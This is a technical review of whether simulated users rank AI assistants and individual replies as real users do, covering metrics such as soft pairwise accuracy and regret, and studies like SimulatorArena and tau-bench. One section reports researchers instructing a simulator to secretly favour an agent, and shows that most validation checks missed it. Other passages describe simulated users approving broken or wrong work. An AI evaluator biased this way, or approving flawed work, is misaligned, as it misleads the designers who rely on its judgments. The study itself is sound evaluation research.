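Such ties can be common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score finished responses from 0 to 100, without simulating a user. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs were tied, compared with 16.1% in the reference scores. When GPT-5 scored one response higher, its ranking was correct 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers that figure to 55.2%.

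Asking GPT-5 directly which of two responses was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on a separate set of 7,000 pairs and made its choices much more useful. That set included 500 easy pairs, and Landesberg found the benefit less reliable when there were four responses to choose from. Still, a simulated user who compares two conversations might reveal preferences that don't show up in separate ratings.

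Near-ties need different treatment because the human data may not establish which option is better. Thompson and colleagues propose soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confident the two sets of scores are about each pair:

$$\mathrm{SPA} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|\right)$$

Here $p^h_{ij}$ is a p-value calculated from the human scores, and $p^m_{ij}$ is the corresponding value from the metric. $p^h_{ij}$ is near 0 if the human scores are strong evidence that option $i$ is better, near 1 if they are strong evidence that option $j$ is better, and about 0.5 if they don't show which is better. The researchers calculate each p-value by repeatedly shuffling the system labels on the translations and counting how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one.

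Suppose people have no overall preference between two replies, so $p^h_{ij}$ is 0.5. A simulator value of 0.01, which strongly favors the first reply, scores 0.51 for the pair, while a value of 0.5 scores 1. If people strongly favored the second reply, with $p^h_{ij}$ at 0.99, the simulator value of 0.01 would score only 0.02.

Soft accuracy also separates metrics that tie on plain accuracy. In one WMT dataset with 14 translation systems, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct values of plain pairwise accuracy, but each had a different soft accuracy. WMT adopted the soft version in 2024. Designers of user simulators should use similar numbers of real and simulated conversations. With thousands of simulated conversations, almost every pair would be ranked with high statistical confidence, however small the difference, and the simulator's score would fall wherever the human data were too sparse to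 give similar confidence.

### Very weak options

One very bad option can produce a high correlation by itself. In a constructed example, four good replies have real scores of 70, 68, 66 and 64, and a nonsensical reply has a score of 10. A simulator scores the good replies 64, 66, 68 and 70, which reverses their order, and the nonsensical one 10. Pearson's r is 0.98, but Spearman's rho is 0 and Kendall's tau is −0.2, so the two rank correlations are much better indicators of the error. The assistant sends the reply the simulator scored highest, which is the worst of the four good ones, for a regret of 6 points.

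Weak replies can also inflate rank measures. If there were five weak replies, all in the right order, pairwise accuracy would rise to 83% and tau to 0.67, but regret would still be 6.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this problem in WMT's 2019 results. For English-to-German translation, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across 22 systems. Without two unusually weak systems, the correlation was −0.01.

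Their remedy starts by identifying outliers from the human scores $s$:

$$z = \frac{s - \mathrm{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \mathrm{median}\left(|s - \mathrm{median}(s)|\right)}$$

Mathur and colleagues remove systems for which $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5 and recalculate the correlation. Medians are useful here because an extreme score hardly changes them. The researchers ignore the metric's scores at this step because a large difference between people's ratings of a system and the metric's is evidence of an error in the metric.

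Removing outliers can also hide mistakes. In translation from Gujarati to English, most metrics overrated one very poor system, and the correlation for the popular metric BLEU rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when that system was removed. It is best to report the correlation both with and without outliers, because a designer who uses a simulator to select responses needs to know if it overrates a terrible one.

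### Few options

A simulator that ranks three assistants at random gets the whole order right one time in six. With five options, a random order has a tau of at least 0.8 about 4% of the time. Correlations based on only a few options are also imprecise. Under the usual normal approximation, an r of 0.90 from five options has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. For eight options and an r of 0.91, as in the PrimeSim comparison, the interval is about 0.57 to 0.98.

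Mathur and colleagues show how unstable such figures can be. For German to English translation, they calculated the correlation between BLEU and human scores in groups of four systems of neighbouring quality. The correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Small differences between systems add to this instability, since a little noise can then change their order.

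The robot study with five policies has the same weakness. One simulator, VLA-Arena, had a rho of 0 when the visual conditions changed and a rho of 1 when the wording of the instructions changed. The simulator may model one kind of change better than the other, but five policies are too few to tell. More rollouts would make each policy's score more precise, but there would still be only five policies to rank.

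When ranking candidate responses, the number of conversations matters more than the number of responses in each. Four responses give six pairs to compare, so 500 conversations with four responses each give 3,000. The six pairs from one conversation aren't independent, so the confidence interval for agreement should come from resampling whole conversations, as Landesberg did with prompts.

### Noisy human data

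Even a perfect simulator would not agree perfectly with noisy human ratings. If the simulator's scores equal the true averages, the highest correlation it can expect is approximately

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of true averages}}{\text{variance of true averages} + \text{variance of noise}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the true average ratings of different replies have a standard deviation of 0.5, while individual ratings of the same reply have a standard deviation of 2. The highest expected correlation is 0.62 with 10 users per reply and 0.93 with 100. A simulator with a correlation of 0.55 would therefore be close to the maximum in a study with 10 users per reply, but far below it in a study with 100.

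Pairwise accuracy has a similar limit. In the earlier constructed study, with 50 people per response, even a perfect simulator would match the observed order of a pair only about 70% of the time.

*Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges* (Ai and Litman, 2008) shows how much averaging helps. Thirty students judged 180 conversations between a computer physics tutor and either a real student or one of three simulated ones. Two judges rated each conversation on a five-point scale for whether the student was human, and they gave the same rating only 22.8% of the time.

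The combined ratings still ranked the four kinds of student as the researchers had expected, with real students first and a simulator that picked answers at random last. But only the random simulator differed significantly from the others, so a metric that ordered the top three differently might not be wrong. Soft pairwise accuracy accounts for this uncertainty, and a designer can also report how well one half of the human raters agrees with the other half.

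### Whole assistants and single responses

*Assistant-level agreement* is agreement about which assistant is better overall, and *response-level agreement* is agreement about which reply is better at one point in one conversation. The first doesn't imply the second. Suppose assistants X and Y both reply in 100 conversations. X's reply is better by 10 points in 60 of them and Y's is better by 10 points in the other 40, so X leads by 2 points on average. A simulator that predicts a 2-point lead for X in every conversation gets the average lead exactly right. But using it to choose replies is the same as always sending X's, which is the worse reply in 40 conversations.

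A simulator can also rank every pair of replies correctly but rank the assistants in the wrong order. Suppose assistant X's reply is better by 1 point in 90 conversations and assistant Y's is better by 20 points in the other 10. Y leads by 1.1 points on average. If the simulator orders every pair correctly but estimates each gap at 1 point, it puts X ahead by an average of 0.8 points.

Driving research shows a similar gap between groups and individuals. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy (2020) had 30 experienced drivers take a road test and drive in two simulators. The simulators gave largely equivalent results, and harder scenarios had the expected effects. But drivers' performance in the simulators had little relation to the errors an expert assessor recorded on the road. A researcher could use such a simulator to study which scenarios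 are harder for drivers in general, but not to predict which of these drivers would do best on the road.

Groeger and Murphy found the assessor's ratings reliable, so noise in the road test is unlikely to explain the low correlation. They argue that driving consists of many largely separate skills. All the drivers were experienced, which may also have reduced the correlation, since similar drivers are harder to rank.

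Pooling replies from many conversations can also hide poor agreement about which reply is better within each conversation. In a constructed example, two replies in an easy conversation have real scores of 80 and 78, and two in a difficult one have 30 and 28. A simulator scores the first pair 78 and 80, and the second pair 28 and 30. Pearson's r across all four replies is 0.997, although the simulator ranks the worse reply higher in both conversations. The correlation is high because the simulator, like the real scores, puts the replies in the easy conversation about 50 points above those in the difficult one.

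Landesberg compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The overall correlation was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores reduced it to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, but these differences do not help choose a response to a particular prompt. Deutsch and colleagues describe the equivalent calculation for translation, which computes agreement separately for each source sentence and then averages the results.

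### Regret within a conversation

The measure that fits response selection is the regret in each conversation, averaged over conversations. If $V_k(a)$ is the real outcome of reply $a$ in conversation $k$, and $\hat a_k$ is the reply with the highest simulated outcome, then over $K$ conversations

$$\text{average regret} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\max_a V_k(a) - V_k(\hat a_k)\right]$$

This measure avoids several of the problems above. Shared bias doesn't affect it. Swapping two equally good replies doesn't change the score, and swapping two nearly equal ones changes it only slightly. Bad replies that the simulator correctly avoids don't improve its score.

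Regret is in the same units as the outcome, so its size needs a comparison. A regret of 0.1 is good if the replies differ by several points and poor if they differ by 0.1. Landesberg divides the improvement over a random choice by the improvement that perfect selection would achieve, and calls the result *recovery*:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{average regret}}{\text{average regret of a random choice}}$$

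In the example with five responses, simulator 1 recovers 50% of the possible improvement and simulator 2 recovers 100%. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 recovered only 21.0%. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Noisy human data can make regret look larger than it is, because the reply with the highest observed rating often scored well partly by chance. Suppose four replies are equally good, and 10 users rate each of them with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the four observed averages will be about 0.65 points above the true average. Any simulator will then appear to have an average regret of 0.65, even though no choice could have been better. Researchers can remove this inflation by using half of the users to identify the best reply and the other half to measure its outcome, but this can understate regret because the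 first half may miss the best reply.

Comparing two simulators doesn't require finding the best reply at all. Its outcome appears in both regrets and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{regret}_1 - \text{regret}_2 = V(\hat a_2) - V(\hat a_1)$$

A designer can compare two simulators by randomly assigning real users to receive the reply that one or the other picks, then comparing the average outcomes. Only conversations in which the simulators pick different replies affect the result.

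## What comparisons with real users have found

To check whether simulated users rank options as real users do, researchers need both groups to try the same options. The studies that come closest to this have mostly compared whole assistants, because an average over many conversations is far less noisy than the outcome of one reply.

### Nine assistants in tutoring and writing

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants, from GPT-4o down to Microsoft's small Phi-3 models. In 450 conversations, the worker chose a mathematics problem and worked through it with an AI tutor. In the other 459, the worker wrote an email, a creative piece or a blog post with the assistant's help. After each conversation, the worker rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

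The researchers then put GPT-4o in the worker's place and ran the conversations again. A separate GPT-4o judge rated the assistant in each one on the same scale. The basic simulator was given only the task and some background. Other versions also received a profile of the worker that GPT-4o had compiled from the real conversation. A profile could cover what the worker knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification.

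Profiles raised Spearman's rho from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. Dou and colleagues calculated each figure over 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of nine assistants with three difficulty levels in tutoring or three document types in writing. Their appendix gives rho for single conversations and for the nine assistants.

| Spearman's rho with real users' ratings | Tutoring, basic | Tutoring, best profile | Writing, basic | Writing, best profile |
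|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

A correlation over the 27 groups can be high because the simulator predicts which assistants are better or because it predicts which tasks go badly. In a constructed example, real users rate every assistant on easy problems above any assistant on medium ones, and every assistant on medium problems above any assistant on hard ones. A simulator orders the three difficulty levels correctly but reverses the order of the nine assistants within each level. Its rho over the 27 groups is still 0.78, slightly above the best result in tutoring.

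That didn't happen in tutoring, where the simulator also ordered the assistants well. But in writing, rho falls from 0.70 over the groups to 0.37 over the assistants. Averaging over more conversations should reduce noise and raise agreement, as it did in tutoring, so document type probably accounts for part of the 0.70. Nine assistants are too few to be sure, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.37 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 by the usual approximation.

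The appendix also reports Kendall's tau, which can be converted into the number of pairs of assistants, out of 36 for nine assistants, that a simulator ranked in the wrong order. In tutoring, the basic simulator reversed two pairs and the profile-based one reversed five, so the profile that helped most over the 27 groups made the ranking of assistants slightly worse. In writing, the basic simulator reversed 15 pairs and the profile-based one reversed 13. A random order would reverse 18 pairs on average, and would reverse 13 or fewer about 18% of the time.

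The simulator's ranking mistakes in writing would have made little difference to users. Seven of the nine assistants had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so a designer who picked the wrong one of those seven would have lost at most 0.37 points. The two Phi-3 models were worse, at 7.45 and 5.92. The simulator also scored these two low but ordered the other seven poorly, which is why Pearson's r over the nine assistants was 0.93 while rho was only 0.37.

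### How much the profile and the judge contribute

Dou and colleagues also had the GPT-4o judge rate the real conversations. Over the same 27 groups, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. With this judge, even a perfect simulated user would probably not have raised the correlation much above those figures. Replacing the person with a simulator lowered it by a further 0.06 in tutoring and 0.19 in writing, so the simulator was a larger weakness than the judge only in writing.

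In writing tasks, much of the improvement does not require a profile. The basic simulator's messages averaged 124 words, while real users' averaged 33. Giving the simulator a range of message lengths taken from the real conversation raised rho over the 27 groups from 0.55 to 0.71, as high as the full profile did. In tutoring, controlling length raised rho less, from 0.61 to 0.66, and the description of how the student interacted mattered more.

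The simulators that were hardest to distinguish from real users were not the best at ranking. In one test, a language model read a real and a simulated conversation and guessed which one involved the real user. For the most convincing tutoring simulator, the model's accuracy was 5 percentage points from chance, but the simulator's rho over the groups was 0.63. For the simulator with a rho of 0.77, accuracy was 15 points from chance.

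The 0.77 and 0.70 are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried ten configurations and, for each task, reported the score of the best one on the same conversations they had used to choose it. The gains over the basic simulator were statistically significant, but some of the best configuration's lead is likely due to chance.

Besides ratings, the tutoring data record whether each student reached the correct answer, an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. About two-thirds of the real students did. Dou and colleagues scored the simulators with macro F1, which averages how well they predicted successes and how well they predicted failures. The best simulator scored 0.67. Random guesses that predicted success at the real students' rate would score 0.5.

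Real users' ratings of a tutor are a poor substitute for measuring whether its students get the right answer. Students gave Phi-3 medium the second-lowest average rating, 5.67, yet 79% of those who worked with it got the right answer, the highest share for any tutor. Across the nine tutors, average rating and the share of correct answers were only weakly correlated (rho of about 0.3). Each tutor had 50 conversations or fewer, so many of the differences in success could be noise, and students chose their own problems. Still, a simulator that reproduced the ratings perfectly would not necessarily pick the tutor whose students solve the most problems.

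### Nine agents ranked by users' reactions

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also ranked nine agents. It used 351 real sessions in which people had asked AI agents to build products such as web apps, games and automated workflows. Six user simulators took the users' place and worked with the same nine agents.

The researchers did not ask for ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each message after the opening request and labelled it as accepting the work, extending the task, correcting, redirecting or rejecting. The satisfaction total for a session is

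$$s = N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}$$

where each $N$ counts a reaction and $N_{\text{stop}}$ records the end of the session. Each agent's score is its total divided by the number of reactions. A constructed session with two acceptances, one correction and a stop would score $(2 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5$.

For the real ranking, the same model labelled users' reactions in about 1,000 separate sessions per agent. The table scores each simulator from 0 to 100. The ranking score combines the order of the agents with the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Population fidelity measures how closely simulated users as a group match real ones, for example in how often they report bugs. Individual fidelity measures whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents.

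| Simulator | Ranking | Population fidelity | Individual fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena method, gpt-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench method, gpt-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained on user behaviour | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

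SimulatorArena's method ranked the agents best, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67. The Sonnet 5 simulator had the highest overall and population scores, but its tau was only 0.44. If there were no ties, SimulatorArena's method reversed 6 of the 36 pairs of agents and Sonnet 5 reversed 10. Random orders reach a tau of 0.44 about 6% of the time and 0.67 less than 1% of the time, so both simulators probably carry some information about which agents are better. The difference of four pairs is too small to establish that one simulator is generally better at ranking.

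In this comparison, a simulator's population fidelity, or how closely it resembled the user population, did not predict how well it ranked agents. Among the 15 pairs of simulators, the one with the higher population score had the higher ranking score in seven pairs and the lower one in seven, with one tie. Individual fidelity was a better predictor. The simulator with the higher individual score had the higher ranking score in ten pairs and the lower one in four. These results come from only six simulators, which is a small sample.

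The ranking from real users is also less reliable than one based on human ratings. The messages came from real users, but a language model labelled what each one meant, and the same model labelled the simulated messages. If it tends to label polite criticism as acceptance, both rankings may contain the same error. The formula also counts the end of a session as a good sign, although some users stop because they have given up. The result therefore shows how well simulators reproduce users' labelled reactions, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with what the finished products were worth to the people who asked for them.

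### Simulated users with a favourite

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the usual checks could detect a simulator that is unfair to some of the options. They instructed the simulated user to favour a particular agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and responding more warmly. This is response-specific bias at the level of the agent. They replayed the same sessions with and without the instruction and compared the two versions' scores on four sets of tests.

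The favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks. It lowered tau with the real ranking by 0.04 on average, a drop that Zhou and colleagues could distinguish from zero. None of the measures from SimulatorArena or two other test suites, VISTA and SWE-Together, fell reliably. A simulated user with a favourite can still do well on most of these measures, which check things like whether its messages read like a real user's or whether it sticks to its profile.

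The contrast is less sharp than a count of hits and misses suggests. SimulatorArena's suite includes its own ranking comparison, where the result fell by 0.03 with a confidence interval that included zero. Reversing one pair out of 36 lowers tau by 0.056, so even the detected drop averages less than one extra reversed pair. A reversal could still be serious if the pair includes the best agent.

A follow-up test checked how well each measure separates clean sets of sessions from contaminated ones. The result is the probability that a clean set scores higher than a contaminated one, so 0.5 is chance level. When all the targeted agents' sessions were contaminated, the ranking measure reached 0.99 and the best measure from any other suite reached 0.64. When only 10% were contaminated, the figures fell to 0.55 and 0.51, so no measure reliably detected a small amount of favouritism.

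The ranking measure requires a ranking from real users, and a designer who already has one for these agents has less need of a simulator. The check is more useful when the designer validates a simulator on agents that real users have tried and then applies it to new agents, assuming it has no special bias for or against them.

Favouritism was one of ten faults that the researchers introduced deliberately. Their own suite detected all ten, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together detected six each, and VISTA detected five. The same team chose the faults and designed the suite, so the suite may miss faults the team didn't think of. One fault, approving broken work, is especially relevant to ranking. VISTA's best measure almost always scored simulated users with this fault higher than normal ones.

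Another fault is that a model compiling a user's profile may record complaints about one agent as a character trait. If the user complained throughout a session because of a bad experience with that agent, the simulated user then criticises even an agent that does everything right. Adding this fault lowered tau by 0.06.

In SimulatorArena, the same mistake could have inflated agreement. Each profile came from a conversation with one of the assistants being tested, and the interaction profile included the user's expressions of frustration and confidence. If a bad tutor frustrated a student, the simulated student could start out frustrated and have another bad conversation with that tutor. Part of the agreement would then come from information in the profile about the real result. Dou and colleagues don't measure this effect, but they avoid it in a later benchmark of 18 assistants by using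 the same profiles for every assistant.

Simulated users can also fail to distinguish between agents even when no one has deliberately introduced a fault. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both image files, while another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The same simulated user, with the same profile, called both results "perfect".

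### Single conversations

An assistant that chooses among replies needs the simulator to be right about individual conversations, where agreement with real users is much lower. In SimulatorArena, the best profile-based simulators had a tau of about 0.26 for individual conversations in both tasks. Ignoring ties, this means they ordered about 63% of conversation pairs correctly.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the people themselves. By chance, some pairs of workers had used the same assistant on the same topic or problem. Of the 186 such pairs in writing, 42% gave ratings more than one point apart. Of the 34 pairs in tutoring, 56% did, and in 35% only one of the two solved the problem.

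*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* reuses the 909 conversations to test a different kind of simulator. After each of the assistant's replies, the simulator writes a private assessment, including a rating from 1 to 5, before it writes the user's next message. The researchers gave the simulator the real conversation up to each reply, averaged its ratings, and compared the average with the score the real user gave at the end. They tested both models they had only prompted to play a user and models they had trained on WildChat conversations with added assessments.

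| Spearman's rho with real ratings | Writing | Tutoring | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, prompted | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 4 billion parameters, trained | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion parameters, prompted | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 12 billion parameters, trained | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion parameters, prompted | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 27 billion parameters, trained | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

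Training helped the smaller simulators, mostly in writing. The gain at 27 billion parameters was not statistically significant, and larger trained simulators did not agree better with people. Under a normal model, the smallest simulators' values of 0.24 and 0.38 correspond to ordering about 58% and 63% of randomly chosen pairs correctly.

Even these figures may overstate how well the simulators compare conversations of the same kind. Real users gave higher ratings in writing than in tutoring, so a simulator's overall correlation rises somewhat if it just rates writing conversations higher. A prompted simulator based on Qwen, another family of models, had a rho of 0.23 in writing and 0.22 in tutoring, but 0.25 for the two combined.

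The test also leaves out the hardest part of choosing a response by simulation, which is predicting how the conversation would go. The simulator read the real conversation between the user and the assistant. A simulator that generates the conversation itself can make mistakes there as well as in the rating.

The same study has some evidence about reactions to individual replies, from comparing simulated and real users' next messages in 4,000 held-out WildChat conversations. The trained simulator with 4 billion parameters objected to 55% of the replies that real users had objected to, and 92% of its objections were to such replies. This is encouraging, but Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which real and simulated messages counted as objections. The study also reports correlations of up to 0.49 with turn-by-turn reference ratings on this set. However, Gemini produced those ratings after reading the user's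 next message, and the simulator that scored 0.49 was also Gemini.

### Single decisions

Choosing among replies requires several options at the same point, and *BrandEval* (Gan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides them for companies responding to product crises. Its data cover 41,058 decision points from Chinese social media, such as a company having to answer complaints about a fault. Each record contains a response based on what the company said, two alternatives written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a label for the preferred response.

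Language models helped produce the labels, and the researchers checked 1,000 of the labels against votes from crowd workers. The labels and votes agreed in 78% of cases, compared with about a third expected from random choices among three options. The winning response got 63% of the votes on average, so the crowd workers often disagreed with each other.

This is evidence about which response people prefer when they read the options side by side. It doesn't show which would have restored the most trust, because the company published only one of the three.

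Gan and colleagues simulate those consequences in a separate environment, where a company posts over 20 rounds and simulated consumers and competitors react. For three real crises involving electric cars, they compared the companies' simulated reputations with reputation scores derived from actual posts. The correlations over time, allowing for a short delay, were between 0.60 and 0.80. The researchers call this comparison a sanity check. It is not evidence that the simulator ranks statements correctly, because a simulator can track the rise and fall of one crisis without correctly predicting whether a different statement would have ended it sooner.

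Their simulations show that the ranking can depend on the chosen outcome. They ranked language models by the quality of a single written analysis and again by how the models performed over 20 simulated rounds. Neither ranking involved real consumers. The two rankings tended to agree when the outcome was the company's final reputation (tau of 0.67) or how little opinion polarised (0.82), and to disagree when it was the stability of the company's reputation (−0.33) or its speed of recovery (−0.24).

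The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues recorded something closer to a real decision, the level of care that people chose after consulting a language model. For ranking models, the main problem may be that its simulated patients were either all right or all wrong in most combinations of model and scenario. Comparing two such results within a scenario can show only a tie or a gap of 100 percentage points. A difference of 5 or 10 points between two models, which might matter a great deal across many patients, would either be hidden or be greatly exaggerated.

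### The missing test of single responses

A direct test of whether simulation can choose responses would give each of two replies that an assistant could have sent at the same point to comparable real users, measure the users' outcomes, and check whether a simulator had predicted the better reply. None of these studies did this, and there is almost no evidence of this kind on real outcomes.

Some existing data could help test whether simulators judge individual replies as people do. Workers in SimulatorArena could give each reply a thumbs up or down, but Dou and colleagues evaluated the simulators on whole conversations and left finer analysis to future work. Researchers could also test whether a simulator prefers the replies that people picked in the side-by-side experiment by Suh and colleagues, although those choices don't show what the replies led to.

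A direct test would have to be large. In a constructed example, two replies typically differ by half a point on a ten-point scale, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and a simulator picks the better reply 63% of the time. Users who get the simulator's choice would rate the conversation 0.13 points higher, on average, than users who get the other reply. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 3,700 people in each group. With one conversation per person, that is roughly eight times as many conversations as SimulatorArena collected. At SimulatorArena's cost of $5.33 to $6.50 per human conversation, the test would cost between $39,000 and $48,000.

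## How unrealistic user behaviour reverses rankings

A simulated user who is too helpful, patient or knowledgeable causes response-specific bias, meaning larger errors for some candidate responses than for others, because some responses depend more on how the user behaves. A clarifying question helps only if it brings out something the user would otherwise have left unsaid, and a confirmation step helps only if the user might have made a mistake.

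### A user who volunteers every detail

In a constructed example, a user leaves out a detail that the assistant needs. The assistant can ask for it or answer at once. The conversation succeeds 80% of the time if the user eventually supplies the detail and 30% otherwise. Asking drives a few users away, which lowers success by 5 percentage points. Among real users, 70% supply the detail if the assistant asks, and 30% mention it later if the assistant answers at once. The simulated user always supplies it, whether or not the assistant asks.

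| Constructed example | Real users who supply the detail | Real success | Simulated users who supply the detail | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 70% | 0.60 | 100% | 0.75 |
| Answer at once | 30% | 0.45 | 100% | 0.80 |

The simulator overestimates the value of asking by 0.15 and of answering at once by 0.35. The 0.20 difference between these errors is larger than asking's true advantage of 0.15, so the system answers at once, with a regret of 0.15.

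If $r$ is the share of users who supply the detail when asked and $p$ is the share who supply it anyway, asking changes the success rate by

$$0.5\,(r - p) - 0.05$$

Asking is therefore better if it raises the share by more than 10 points. The simulator has to get this increase roughly right, but it can be wrong about how much users disclose overall. With shares of 95% and 55%, it would overestimate both success rates and still predict the gap between them exactly.

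Simulated users can also err in the opposite direction, by answering clarifying questions more fully than real users do. *MIMESIS* (2026) notes that real users may leave preferences unstated and answer clarifying questions incompletely, and it trains a simulator to reproduce 13 such behaviours. If only 35% of real users supplied the detail when asked, asking would succeed 42.5% of the time, slightly less often than answering at once. A simulation in which 70% of users withhold the detail at first, but all supply it when asked, would still estimate success at 75% for asking and 45% for answering at once. CollabLLM's instruction to stay vague early on doesn't guard against this error, although it does guard against the earlier one.

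Early disclosure can also remove the choice. If the simulator writes the opening message and includes every detail, the assistant has nothing left to ask. This may be one reason Suh and colleagues got a better assistant when they replaced simulated opening messages with real ones.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measured many of these behaviours on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. In the study, 451 people played the customer across 165 airline and retail tasks, with three human conversations per task, and 31 simulators played the customer in the same tasks.

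People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They used polite phrases in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for identification, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns.

Simulated users also reacted to problems differently from people. In an airline task, the agent couldn't match the customer's booking to the right trip. The human customer bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation, but GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and approved adding three bags to one of the bookings. A user this forgiving could hide the harm done by a careless reply. Across all conversations, GPT-4o changed its request or approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.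 These figures come from matching words in every message, not just those that followed a mistake, so they don't establish how simulators react to errors.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators gave rates above the human one, while the four specialised simulators gave lower rates. The calibration error is the average absolute gap between simulated and human success across five groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. It ranged from 0.081 to 0.339 across the simulators, and was also 0.081 when separate groups of people were compared with one another.

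Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched that human figure but scored 60.3 out of 100 on an overall index of similarity to people, among the worst of the simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0, and a calibration error of 0.119. Simulators that behaved more like people on average did not always give more accurate success rates.

These success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, but people judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed it were successful. Simulated ratings would not be an adequate replacement, because GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, although it slightly underrated task completion.

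Telling a simulator to behave more realistically did not fix the problem. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It then put 38% of its words in the first two messages, down from 43% and closer to the human 32%. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, up from 7% and further from the human 6%, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

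*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) suggests that an assistant's score can depend heavily on how much the simulated user discloses. The same GPT-4o assistant scored 0.85 on mathematics tasks with a simulated user that revealed 97.1% of the required information, and 0.46 with UserLM-8b, which revealed 76.5%. On coding tasks, where the two simulators revealed similar amounts, the scores were 0.70 and 0.63. Disclosure may not explain the whole difference, because UserLM-8b also added demands of its own far more often. The lower score is not necessarily more realistic, because in the airline and retail tasks UserLM-8b gave nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

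### What studies of one assistant can show

The 451-person study could not have detected a rank reversal, because people talked only to GPT-5.2. Only simulated users talked to the second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Lost in Simulation* used GPT-4o as the agent even when comparing simulators. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) cites these two studies and SimulatorArena as evidence that changing simulators can reorder models, but the first two, both τ-bench studies, don't report a ranking of assistants. Their results show errors in the level of estimated outcomes and suggest how reversals could arise.

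*Lost in Simulation* compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 retail tasks. Overall success rates were close, at 50.0% in simulation and 45.2% with American participants. But people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulator never did, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by only five simulated runs, and some tasks that failed every time would have succeeded in further runs.

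An error that depends only on the user or the difficulty of the task is the same for every reply in a conversation, so it doesn't change their ranking. The larger calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) would not affect the choice of reply if every reply's score fell by the same amount with a given user. The same applies to the error for participants in India, which was equally large among people aged 18 to 34.

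But some replies may be affected less than others. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers, 25.2% with Standard American English speakers and 32.2% with simulated users. A reply that checks the details before acting could therefore help some users more than the simulator predicts.

The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation. In a constructed example, a task fails only if the user makes a mistake or leaves. A confirmation step catches every mistake but drives away 5% of users. If 12% of real users make a mistake, confirming raises success from 88% to 95%. If only 3% of simulated users do, the simulator predicts that confirming lowers success from 97% to 95%, so the system skips it.

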